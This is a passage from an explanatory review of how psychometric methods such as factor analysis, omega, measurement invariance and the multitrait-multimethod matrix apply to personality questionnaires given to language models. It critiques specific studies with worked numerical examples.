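Exploratory factor analysis estimates how strongly each item loads on each factor, without the researcher specifying which items belong together. The researcher chooses how many factors to keep and tries to interpret them. If the BFI-2 works as intended, its 12 extraversion items load strongly on one factor and weakly on the other four, and the items for each of the other traits load strongly on their own factor and weakly on the rest.

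In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which items load on which factor and usually fixes the remaining loadings at zero. The software then searches for the parameter values that best reproduce the observed variances and covariances.

### CFI and RMSEA

Researchers judge a confirmatory model by fit indices, most often the comparative fit index (CFI) and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA). Both start from chi-square, a measure of the discrepancy between the model's predictions and the data. Chance alone should give even a correct model a chi-square about equal to its degrees of freedom (the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of estimated values). Any excess over the degrees of freedom counts as misfit.

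CFI = 1 − misfit of the model / misfit of a baseline model in which no items correlate

RMSEA = √(misfit of the model / (degrees of freedom × (n − 1)))

Here n is the number of respondents. A perfect model has a CFI of 1 and an RMSEA of 0.

Suppose 100 respondents answer a 12-item scale. The data contain 78 variances and covariances, and a one-factor model estimates 12 loadings and 12 residual variances, which leaves 54 degrees of freedom. If chi-square is 154, the misfit (chi-square minus the degrees of freedom) is 100. If the baseline model's misfit is 500, the CFI is 1 − 100/500 = 0.80 and the RMSEA is √(100 / (54 × 99)), or about 0.14. Sühr and colleagues use the common cutoffs of at least 0.95 for the CFI and at most 0.06 for the RMSEA, so this model would fail both.

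### McDonald's omega

Omega is a reliability coefficient that researchers calculate from the loadings. For a scale with one factor and items with a variance of 1, *Best Alternatives to Cronbach's Alpha Reliability in Realistic Conditions* gives this formula:

omega = (sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of residual variances)

With loadings of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the square of the sum is 5.76 and the residual variances add up to 2.20, so omega is 5.76 / 7.96 = 0.72. This equals the true reliability in the earlier example with these loadings, which alpha underestimated at 0.66. If all the loadings are equal, omega and alpha are the same.

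Many scales have narrower factors in addition to a general one. The BFI-2's extraversion items, for instance, cover sociability, assertiveness and energy level. Omega total, the version that extends the formula above, counts the variance from all these factors as reliable. Hierarchical omega is the share of the total score's variance that comes from the general factor alone. Sühr and colleagues give the standard formula:

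hierarchical omega = (sum of general-factor loadings)² × variance of the general factor / variance of the total score

The table applies the coefficients to the three 60-item scales from earlier examples, with a variance of 1 for every item.

| Correlations between items | Alpha | Omega total | Hierarchical omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 everywhere | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Six facets: 0.4 within a facet, 0.1 between facets | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
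| Two unrelated halves: 0.3 within a half, 0 between halves | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.00 |

In the scale with six facets, each item loads on the general factor at √0.1, or about 0.32. The 60 loadings add up to about 19, and the square of that sum is 360. Dividing this by the variance of the total score, 576, gives a hierarchical omega of 0.625. The scale with two unrelated halves has no general factor, yet its alpha and omega total both exceed 0.90. Researchers who report "omega" should therefore specify whether they mean omega total or hierarchical omega.

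*Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population* treats a hierarchical omega above 0.80 as a sign that most of the variance comes from a single source, but notes that psychometricians dispute the cutoff. Both versions of omega also depend on the factor model used to calculate them. *A Review of Key Likert Scale Development Advances* cautions that omega requires a well-fitting model. *Overestimation of Internal Consistency by Coefficient Omega* describes correlation patterns that make omega too high even though the items are rather heterogeneous.

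Serapio-García and colleagues report an omega of 1.00 for all five IPIP-NEO scales of PaLM 62B, the base model whose alphas were as low as −0.55. These omegas are clearly wrong, and the software may be the cause. The researchers ran their exploratory factor analyses with the R package psych, whose omega function by default flips any item that loads negatively on the general factor.

If prompt wording moved all of PaLM 62B's ratings up or down together, the function would flip the reverse-keyed items back, undoing the correct scoring. With correlations of 0.95 between the raw ratings, omega would then be 0.999. But this would be the reliability of the sum of the raw ratings, which nobody uses as a personality score.

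It is unclear whether Serapio-García and colleagues calculated omega this way, because the formula in their preprint contains no factor loadings and, under the definitions given there, leads to division by zero.

### Measurement invariance

Researchers often compare a model's score with a human average, for example to conclude that a chatbot is more agreeable than most people. This comparison requires measurement invariance, meaning that the same level of the trait leads to the same distribution of answers in both groups.

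Suppose people's average rating of "I am talkative" is 3 + 0.8 × extraversion, where 0 is average extraversion. If the formula for language models is 3.6 + 0.8 × extraversion, a model of average extraversion gives a 3.6 instead of a 3 and looks more talkative than it is. Response bias can cause this kind of shift. If the loading (0.8 in these formulas) is near zero for language models, the item doesn't measure their extraversion.

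Psychometricians test for invariance in steps by fitting a confirmatory model to both groups at once and requiring more and more of its values to match:

- Metric invariance: the loadings are the same.
- Scalar invariance: the starting points (3 and 3.6 in the example) are the same too.
- Invariant uniqueness: the residual variances are also the same.

Comparing average scores normally requires scalar invariance. Before any test of invariance, the factor model has to fit each group separately, and in studies of language models it usually has not.

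*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a lack of invariance could mean either that the test is flawed or that personality works differently in language models, if they have a personality at all. Factor analysis alone cannot show which is true.

### Acceptable alphas, poor fit

Sühr and colleagues were the first to show clearly that language models' answers can have a high alpha without the factor structure the questionnaire assumes. In their BFI-2 runs with 100 personas, the average alphas of 0.70 to 0.94 all looked acceptable. The table lists the alphas from fresh prompts next to the fit indices.

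| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, each trait separately | RMSEA, each trait separately | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

(The human figure in the last column comes from a different Big Five questionnaire with 50 items.)

No model's answers came close to meeting the cutoffs. In an exploratory analysis, the human answers formed five blocks, one for each trait, but no language model's answers did under any prompting method. GPT-4's answers came closest, forming some recognisable blocks.

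Omega did not reveal the problem either, since it was within 0.02 of alpha in every case. Sühr and colleagues call it hierarchical omega, but they calculated it from the one-factor models, which have no narrower factors to separate out. In such models, hierarchical omega equals omega total.

Human answers did not fit these simple models well either. When GPT-4 could see its earlier answers, its one-factor fit (a CFI of 0.78 and an RMSEA of 0.13) was practically the same as people's. Sühr and colleagues argue that neither alpha nor omega is meaningful when the factor model fails, but that would make the human alpha of 0.87 meaningless too. Their claim is too strong for alpha, which is still a lower bound on repeatability if the items' errors are uncorrelated. So none of these coefficients shows that a score reflects one trait.

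More elaborate factor models show the contrast between people and language models more clearly. When each trait had three facets, the CFI for the human answers rose to 0.90 and the RMSEA fell to 0.09. Adding a factor for acquiescence made the human fit acceptable or very nearly acceptable. The software could not fit this last factor model to any of the language models' answers.

The three-facet results for language models are harder to interpret. When GPT-4 could see its earlier answers, its CFI fell from 0.78 with one factor to 0.55 with three. If the three factors are allowed to correlate, the one-factor model is a special case in which they correlate perfectly, so adding facets should not make the fit much worse. Sühr and colleagues probably required the facets to be uncorrelated. If so, the drop may only mean that GPT-4's sociability, assertiveness and energy ratings rise and fall together,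 which would not be a defect in a measure of extraversion.

The sample is also small for a model of 60 items, which tends to lower the CFI even when the model is correct. This affects the last column of the table more than the analyses of one 12-item trait at a time. The paper appeared at a conference in November 2025 but covers versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from June 2023.

### Factor analysis of repeated runs

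Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, ran each model repeatedly, at random temperatures between 0 and 1, instead of giving it personas. They compared answers from 365 people in the United Kingdom with 399 sets of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 387 from GPT-4 and 401 from GPT-4 Turbo. The people and the models answered the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which has 42 items on traits such as sadistic cruelty and grandiose entitlement.

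GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer on every run to some items of both questionnaires, so factor analysis was impossible. On the sadistic cruelty items, it answered "not at all like me" all 401 times. The other two models' answers to the dark-trait scale varied, but the items shared too little variance to justify factor analysis.

The expected six-factor model fitted the human answers to the HEXACO questionnaire only moderately well (CFI = 0.75, RMSEA = 0.07). For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model produced impossible correlations, greater than 1, between factors, and for GPT-4 the software found no solution.

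Peereboom and colleagues then ran exploratory analyses. The human answers gave seven factors that mostly matched the intended traits. For both GPT models, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits, as expected if response bias dominated. GPT-4 also had two small factors made up only of related items, one from honesty-humility and one from emotionality. Holding the temperature constant did not produce a sensible structure in either model.

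Scale scores alone would not have revealed this. In people, honesty-humility correlated negatively with all four dark traits (−0.33 to −0.57). GPT-4's correlations were weaker but also negative (−0.22 to −0.24), which a researcher could have taken as evidence of validity. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were about +0.41, so runs with higher honesty-humility scores also tended to have higher dark-trait scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored above the human average on sadistic cruelty, which could have caused unnecessary alarm about its safety.

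Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the traits may not exist in language models. Their design gives little support for this conclusion, because the runs of one model differ only by chance and temperature, whereas human traits are mainly differences between people. If one stable person completed the HEXACO questionnaire 400 times, we would have no particular reason to expect the day-to-day fluctuations to form six factors.

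They acknowledge that their analysis depends on treating a model as a population, but argue that an individual's scores should still show the expected correlations between honesty and the dark traits. This is unconvincing, because one person's fluctuations around a constant trait need not follow the correlations between people. Their results are strong evidence against interpreting variation between runs as variation in personality, but much weaker evidence about the model's average answers.

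### Panels with one dominant factor

A panel of different models avoids this problem. Zierahn and colleagues first assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories. Items adapted for language models could adequately represent the traits as they might apply to a model, but the original human items did not. The researchers then gave the best inventory to 244 models.

Even with suitable items, the five-factor structure did not appear. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. A model that scored high on one of the four nearly always scored high on the other three, so separate scores for them add little. Differences between models also made up only 3% of the variance in scores, which leaves little for any factor to explain.

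Training may be part of the reason. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning shifted scores toward socially desirable traits. If tuning shifts several traits this way, and shifts them more in some models than in others, those traits will correlate across the panel even if they are separate in people. They could also correlate because some models give more flattering answers than others. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026) instead abandons the human traits and derives factors from models' answers to 300 new items.

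*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* also found one dominant dimension in the scores of 50 models on 45 questionnaires about personality, emotions, values and other topics. A single component (roughly, a factor) accounted for 47.1% of the variance in those scores, and the next for 12.0%. Scores from questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and emotional regulation all had correlations with the first component above 0.9 in absolute value.

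Models at one end of this component tended to agree more with items about inner experience, such as feelings and mental images, and less with socially desirable items. When the models were told to answer as a typical human, they disagreed less on some items, and a score built from those items correlated at 0.864 with the component. This fits the idea that models differ in how willing they are to claim human experiences as their own. The explanation is still incomplete, because six properties of the items, including inner experience and social desirability, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how closely the items tracked the component.

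A good one-factor fit would therefore not be enough to show that a scale measures its intended trait. If an empathy scale's items all depend on whether a model will claim to have feelings, they could share one factor and have a high hierarchical omega without measuring empathy.

### Where human structure partly appears

Some persona studies report more favourable results. Serapio-García and colleagues extracted five factors from the IPIP-NEO answers of 13 models whose data passed basic checks. Over 72% of the items loaded at least 0.30 on the expected factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with below 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

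This is a lenient test. An item with a loading of 0.30 shares only 9% of its variance with the factor and could load more strongly on another. The researchers also named each factor after the trait whose items loaded on it most heavily, which makes agreement more likely. Still, with 300 items and five traits, a rate above 72% suggests that GPT-4o's personas reproduced much of the human structure.

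They also correlated each trait's ordinary score with the score on the matching factor. The correlations averaged 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for Flan-PaLM 540B, and they concluded that the ordinary scores captured the models' variation adequately. But the correlation was only 0.41 for GPT-4o's extraversion and 0.38 for Flan-PaLM 540B's neuroticism, so for those two traits the ordinary score and the factor score largely measured different things.

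Serapio-García and colleagues call this analysis purely exploratory and say factor analysis did not suit their work for three reasons. They were not building a new test, their repeated personas did not vary randomly enough, and they scored traits by averaging items, which they considered sufficient if the other reliability and validity checks succeeded.

The point about personas is sound, but it applies equally to omega, which they relied on even though it comes from a factor model. Their first reason is weak because psychometricians routinely recheck the structure of an established test before using it in a new population. As for the third reason, GPT-4's negative correlations between honesty and the dark traits show how scale scores can look plausible without the expected factors.

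Sühr and colleagues suggest two explanations for why their results were less favourable than those for PaLM models. The IPIP-NEO may work better than the BFI-2 for language models, or the PaLM models may be better at simulating a range of human personalities. Separating these explanations would require giving both questionnaires to the same models under several hundred distinct personas and fitting the same confirmatory models to each.

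Newer evidence suggests that the questionnaire matters. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares the factor loadings of simulated survey respondents with those of people, using a congruence coefficient that equals 1 when the two patterns match. The coefficient averaged 0.83 on a work-performance questionnaire, against 0.37 expected by chance, and all 30 models with a usable factor solution scored above chance.

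On a work-engagement questionnaire, the average congruence was higher, at 0.86, but the level expected by chance was 0.76, and only 27 of 37 models clearly exceeded that. A high congruence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the chance level for the same questionnaire.

The rating format may also hide structure that exists in a model's other output. *From Prompts to Constructs* reports that language models' answers to conventional value questionnaires correlate in ways that are inconsistent with theory. But it also describes work that inferred models' values from freely written text, and those results largely reproduced the circle of human values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, which places compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

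## Convergent and discriminant validity in the multitrait-multimethod matrix

A questionnaire with a clean factor structure may still partly measure how respondents fill in that kind of questionnaire. Psychologists check for this by measuring the same traits in another way and comparing the results. A multitrait-multimethod matrix tabulates the correlations among several traits, each measured by at least two methods.

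Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed the matrix because researchers usually published only fragments of it, such as a single correlation between two tests of one trait. They held that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. A classmate's rating of someone's honesty, for example, reflects the person's honesty but also how classmates use rating forms. Variance that comes from the method is called method variance. Edward Thorndike suspected it in 1920, when ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. That seemed far too high, and the likely cause was a "halo effect", in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every rating.

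Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. Most real comparisons fall between these extremes, so a high correlation between two tests of the same trait is better evidence of validity the less similar their methods are.

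### Four kinds of correlation

Suppose a researcher gives a language model 200 personas and measures each persona's agreeableness and conscientiousness, first with a questionnaire and then with behaviour ratings from judges who read how the persona handled some tasks. The numbers are invented.

| | Questionnaire, agreeableness | Questionnaire, conscientiousness | Behaviour, agreeableness | Behaviour, conscientiousness |
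|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, agreeableness | (0.95) | | | |
| Questionnaire, conscientiousness | 0.75 | (0.94) | | |
| Behaviour, agreeableness | **0.15** | 0.14 | (0.80) | |
| Behaviour, conscientiousness | 0.12 | **0.10** | 0.30 | (0.78) |

The table contains four kinds of entries:

- Same trait, same method: the reliabilities, in parentheses.
- Same trait, different methods: 0.15 and 0.10, in bold. These are the convergent correlations.
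- Different traits, same method: 0.75 for the questionnaire and 0.30 for the behaviour ratings.
- Different traits, different methods: 0.14 and 0.12.

### The criteria in order

Campbell and Fiske gave four criteria. They counted the first as evidence of convergent validity and the other three as evidence of discriminant validity.

1. The convergent correlations are significantly different from zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
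2. Each convergent correlation is higher than the correlations in its row and column that involve a different trait and a different method.
3. Each measure correlates more strongly with another measure of the same trait than with measures of different traits that use the same method.
4. The correlations between traits follow the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

The invented table fails the first criterion. With 200 personas, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant. Agreeableness just reaches that threshold at 0.15, and conscientiousness does not. Both correlations are too small to be of much use, since even 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variance.

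Agreeableness narrowly meets the second criterion (0.15 against 0.14 and 0.12). Conscientiousness fails it because its questionnaire score correlates more strongly with agreeable behaviour (0.14) than with conscientious behaviour (0.10).

Both traits clearly fail the third criterion. The two questionnaire scales correlate at 0.75 with each other but at no more than 0.15 with behaviour ratings of the traits they are supposed to measure. The fourth criterion needs at least three traits, because two traits have only one correlation between them, which is too few to form a pattern.

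Random measurement error explains little of the low correlation between methods. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what it would be without random error, and for agreeableness this gives 0.15 / √(0.95 × 0.80), or only 0.17. Method variance is a more likely explanation. Campbell and Fiske looked for it by comparing the correlation between two traits measured by the same method (0.75 here) with the correlations between those traits measured by different methods (0.12 and 0.14). A researcher who had only the questionnaire would see two excellent reliabilities and might conclude that the traits themselves are related.

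Campbell and Fiske found that method variance usually exceeded trait variance in the matrices they examined. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, peer ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but each rating correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. In a study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, which was about as high as the reliability of either measure. Hunger measured on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in a different apparatus.

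A test can also fail because it correlates too highly with tests of other traits. Three subtests of a "social intelligence" test from the 1930s correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, and at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used different kinds of tasks. These correlations gave little reason to regard social intelligence as a separate ability.

### The IPIP-NEO against the Big Five Inventory

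Serapio-García and colleagues applied the matrix to each of their 18 models, using the IPIP-NEO and the BFI as the two methods. Measuring five traits with two tests gives ten scores and 45 correlations between them. Five of these correlations are convergent (the same trait on different tests), 20 are between different traits on different tests, and 20 are between different traits on the same test.

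A model passed the convergent validity test if its five convergent correlations averaged at least 0.60. For discriminant validity, the researchers compared each convergent correlation with the eight other correlations in its row and column, ignoring minus signs. The average gap had to be at least 0.40. They took both cutoffs from a published set of labels, in which a correlation of 0.60 is "strong" and one of 0.40 is "moderate". Those labels describe the size of a correlation, so they may not suit a difference between two correlations.

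The table lists the results in the preprint.

| Model | Average convergent correlation | Average discriminant correlation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
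| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Five base models (Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral) | −0.01 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.01 |
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |

Seven models meet both requirements, though the preprint is slightly inconsistent about two of them. Its summary table gives gaps of 0.39 for Llama 2-Chat 70B and 0.38 for GPT-4o mini, which would put both just below the cutoff. This is probably a copying error, because those figures are identical to the two models' average discriminant correlations. Subtracting the discriminant correlations from the convergent ones supports the higher gaps.

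The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo show why the discriminant check matters. Its alphas on the IPIP-NEO were between 0.88 and 0.95, and its convergent correlation of 0.84 was well above the cutoff. But its scores for different traits also correlated at 0.55 on average, even across the two tests, so a persona that scored high on one desirable trait tended to score high on the others. A researcher who checked only reliability and convergence would have concluded that the model portrayed five distinct traits, when much of the variation may have been between generally appealing and generally unappealing characters.

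The better models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Serapio-García and colleagues describe the Big Five as weakly intercorrelated in people, but GPT-4o's average discriminant correlation is 0.42, which is moderate by their labels.

Five of the base models have almost no correlations of either kind. Low correlations between different traits are not evidence of discriminant validity if measures of the same trait don't correlate either. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports a similar result for two automated methods of building psychological profiles from people's posts. The methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. The similarly low correlations between different traits show only that the two methods have almost nothing in common, though the paper takes them as a sign that neither method systematically confuses distinct constructs.

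PaLM 62B was the only model whose scores for different traits clearly correlated more strongly with each other than its scores for the same trait did. This supports the earlier suspicion that its highly regular answers reflected something other than the traits.

### What the gap can reveal

Campbell and Fiske knew that two methods are rarely independent. They reasoned that if both contain the same method variance, all the correlations between the methods increase, including the convergent ones. The size of a convergent correlation is then misleading, but the amount by which it exceeds the other correlations remains informative. The gap rule is based on the same reasoning.

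A small model shows how this works. Suppose every score on either test is the sum of three parts: something specific to that trait, a general style that affects all five traits, and noise. The style could be a tendency to describe a character favourably. (Response bias would matter less, because balanced keying largely cancels it.) If the specific part and the style are the same on both tests, then:

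convergent correlation = (specific variance + style variance) / total variance

discriminant correlation = style variance / total variance

gap = specific variance / total variance

The table uses a specific variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1.

| What is specific to each trait | Style variance | Convergent correlation | Discriminant correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trait | 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
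| The trait | 1 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| The trait | 2 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Similar wording in the two tests | 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

A stronger general style raises the convergent correlation, which makes a convergent cutoff alone easier to pass. But it also narrows the gap, and with a style variance of 2 the scores fail the 0.40 rule. GPT-4o's figures are fairly close to the row with a style variance of 1. That does not prove GPT-4o had such a style, because traits that really go together in the 50 biographies would produce the same correlations.

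The multitrait-multimethod matrix cannot detect the problem in the last row. Suppose both tests ask in similar words whether the respondent is talkative, and a model gives similar sentences similar ratings. The two extraversion scores will then correlate with each other but not with the agreeableness scores, whose items use other words. This raises the convergent correlations without changing the discriminant ones, as a real trait would, so no cutoff for the gap between them can distinguish similar wording from a real trait.

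### Two questionnaires, one respondent

The IPIP-NEO and the BFI are both self-rating questionnaires with five response options, though they differ in length and origin. In the preprint's examples, respondents rate how accurate a statement is on the first and how far they agree with it on the second. The same model answered both while playing the same persona, and the researchers paired the scores by prompt wording as well as by biography. On Campbell and Fiske's continuum, this is closer to two versions of one test than to two independent methods, so the 0.90 is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

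Campbell and Fiske discussed almost this design. In one of their matrices, people completed a personality inventory and rated themselves on the same five traits, and their peers rated them too. Averaged over the five traits, the published correlations were 0.52 between the inventory and the self-ratings, 0.33 between the inventory and the peer ratings, and 0.39 between the self-ratings and the peer ratings. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the inventory and the self-ratings shared method variance, which inflated their agreement.

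They also report an example of good agreement between independent methods in people. Trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days on 22 traits. For the four traits with the best evidence of validity, self-ratings correlated at 0.31 to 0.46 with teammates' ratings. By comparison, correlations of 0.90 in language models suggest that the two methods are too alike to provide a serious test.

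The gap rule also leaves out the correlations between different traits within the IPIP-NEO or within the BFI, where method variance is usually most visible. Serapio-García and colleagues compared the convergent correlations with correlations between different traits across the two tests, as the second criterion requires. They also had the data to compare them with the within-test correlations, as the third criterion requires, but that comparison would not have solved the underlying problem. When the methods are nearly the same, any method variance raises the convergent correlations as well.

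Their criterion validity tests have a similar limitation. They correlated the IPIP-NEO scores with 11 scales for attributes related to the Big Five, but these scales are also questionnaires that the same model answered under the same personas. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores, for instance, correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity.

The convergent results indicate that when GPT-4o plays a character, the character's standing on a trait hardly depends on which of the two questionnaires the researcher uses. The base models did not achieve this consistency, and Mistral 7B Instruct barely did. But because both questionnaires rely on self-ratings, the results cannot show whether the character's standing would be the same if the researcher observed its behavior instead.

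### Averages can hide a failing trait

Flan-PaLM 8B passes the cutoff for convergent validity with an average correlation of 0.69. Its two neuroticism scores correlated above 0.80, but its two openness scores correlated below 0.40, a level Serapio-García and colleagues call inadequate. The average therefore doesn't justify using the model's openness scores.

Averaging the gaps between convergent and discriminant correlations can also hide failures. If five traits have gaps of 0.60, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and −0.05, the average is 0.44 and the model passes, even though the last trait's two scores correlate less with each other than they do, on average, with scores for other traits. A single trait can pass wrongly for the same reason. If its convergent correlation is 0.85, seven of its discriminant correlations are 0.35 and the eighth is 0.90, the average gap is 0.43, but the scale correlates more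 strongly with a measure of another trait than with the second measure of its own.

Campbell and Fiske's second criterion would catch both cases, because it compares individual correlations. Serapio-García and colleagues report this check for some of the models. All five convergent correlations were the highest in their row and column for Flan-PaLM 62B and 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Only three of the five met the criterion for Flan-PaLM 8B and Llama 2-Chat 7B.

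An average near zero can also be misleading, because positive and negative correlations can cancel out. According to a note in the preprint, each of the correlations behind PaLM 62B's convergent average of 0.05 was statistically significant at p < 0.0001. With 1,250 rows, a correlation must be at least about 0.11 in absolute value to reach that level. If the note is correct, some of PaLM 62B's convergent correlations must have been negative, meaning that on at least one trait, perhaps extraversion, characters the model scored higher on one test tended to score lower on the other.

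The cutoffs also matter less than the table suggests. Flan-PaLM 62B passes by 0.01, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct exactly meets the cutoff. All the correlations come from about 50 distinct characters, and a different 50 could easily change which models pass.

### A matrix with three methods

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, used methods that differ more. They wanted to know whether a model that plays a particular user or character does so coherently when nobody has an independent description of that person's personality. They measured six narrow traits from the BFI-2, such as assertiveness, respectfulness and productiveness, in three ways:

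- Self-report: the persona rates 18 questionnaire items. The researchers repeated this five times in shuffled order and took the median.
- Scenario choices: in each of 30 everyday situations, the persona picks one of several courses of action. Each option has a fixed score from 1 to 5.
- Open answers: the persona answers 18 questions about its concrete behaviour in its own words, and another language model scores the answers.

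Four recent models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4, played 75 well-known people and fictional characters. The prompts described each person or character in five ways, ranging from raw dialogue to an explicit statement of trait levels. The four models and five kinds of description gave 20 matrices, each with 18 convergent correlations (six traits times three pairs of methods), for a total of 360.

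The convergent correlations averaged 0.73, and 99% of them were significantly above zero. The second criterion held for 79% and the third for 71%. All three held for 68%. The researchers repeated the analysis with personas they built from 200 real conversations between users and chatbots, 100 from each of two public collections. The convergent correlations averaged 0.69 and 0.61, and all three criteria held for 75% and 63%.

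These results are more informative than the 0.90 correlation between two questionnaires, even though their correlations are lower, because a questionnaire item shares less wording with a choice between courses of action than with another questionnaire item. The third criterion also tested for method variance, which was strong enough to make a trait fail in roughly three cases out of ten. The failures were uneven across traits, which an overall pass rate would not show. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test on all three sets of personas. Among the well-known characters, creative imagination met the second criterion in 33% of cases and the third in 18%.

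Creative imagination may have been at an unfair disadvantage because it and one other trait in the set, intellectual curiosity, both belong to openness, and two parts of the same broad trait should correlate. Some of the successes were also easier than they look, because in a fifth of the matrices the prompt stated the character's trait levels.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the same model produced all three sets of answers, and that their checks cannot rule out agreement that comes from the model rather than the persona. A general style would fail the second and third criteria, but a model's stereotype of assertive people could shape its self-ratings, choices and stories in the same way. Correlations with outside trait ratings, made by users of a personality website, were lower, at 0.52 to 0.62. The researchers note that those ratings are noisy and cover only the five broad traits,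 which would also lower the correlations.

### Factor models of the matrix

Campbell and Fiske's criteria are rules for inspecting a table, and they take no account of measurement error. Later psychometricians tried to separate trait from method with confirmatory factor analysis:

score = trait loading × trait + method loading × method + residual

If a questionnaire's extraversion score has a loading of 0.7 on the trait factor and 0.5 on the method factor, the trait accounts for 49% of the variance in the score, the method accounts for 25%, and the remaining 26% is residual. This assumes that the two factors are uncorrelated and that the score and both factors have a variance of 1.

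The model often cannot be estimated. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain that the software frequently finds no solution or returns impossible ones, such as negative variances, even for data simulated to fit the model. Simplified versions are more stable, but they restrict how methods can influence scores, and experts disagree on which to use.

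Marsh and colleagues recommend returning to the original criteria but applying them to better correlations. The researcher first fits a factor model in which several items measure each combination of trait and method. This gives correlations between factors, free of random error, and the researcher then tests the criteria on them statistically. Marsh and colleagues demonstrate the approach on answers from 18,047 students. The first step is difficult with language models because questionnaire factor models have mostly fitted their answers badly.

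### The Fornell-Larcker test and the HTMT ratio

Two other checks for discriminant validity are popular because they need only one questionnaire. The Fornell-Larcker test uses the average variance extracted (AVE), which is the average squared loading of a scale's items on their factor. If four items have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the squares are 0.81, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.49, and the AVE is about 0.65, so the factor accounts for about 65% of an item's variance on average. A scale passes if the square root of its AVE, here 0.80, is higher than its correlation with every other scale.

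The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares correlations between items directly:

HTMT = average correlation between items of different scales / √(average correlation within scale A × average correlation within scale B)

If items correlate at 0.6 within one scale, 0.5 within the other and 0.45 across the two, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio is 0.45 / √(0.6 × 0.5), or 0.82. A ratio near 1 means that items correlate about as strongly across the two scales as within them. Researchers usually want it below 0.85 or 0.90. The ratio equals the correlation between the two scales divided by the square root of the product of their standardized alphas, so it can be estimated from published alphas and correlations.

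Both checks use only correlations within one questionnaire, which make up the block for a single method in Campbell and Fiske's matrix. The term "monotrait" does not refer to a second method. The checks can show that two scales are distinguishable, but not that either agrees with an independent measure.

### The technology-acceptance study

*AI Psychometrics*, which first appeared as a conference paper in January 2025, applies the Fornell-Larcker test to language models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and 248 people answered 13 items about product recommendations on Amazon. The items come from the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory of why people adopt technology, and form three scales: perceived usefulness ("Product recommendations make my shopping experience more interesting"), ease of use, and purchase intention.

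Like Sühr and colleagues, the researchers got too little variation from ordinary runs, so they started each run with a random question and a random answer to it. The model then answered the remaining questions in random order, with all earlier questions and answers in its context. They did this 500 times per model.

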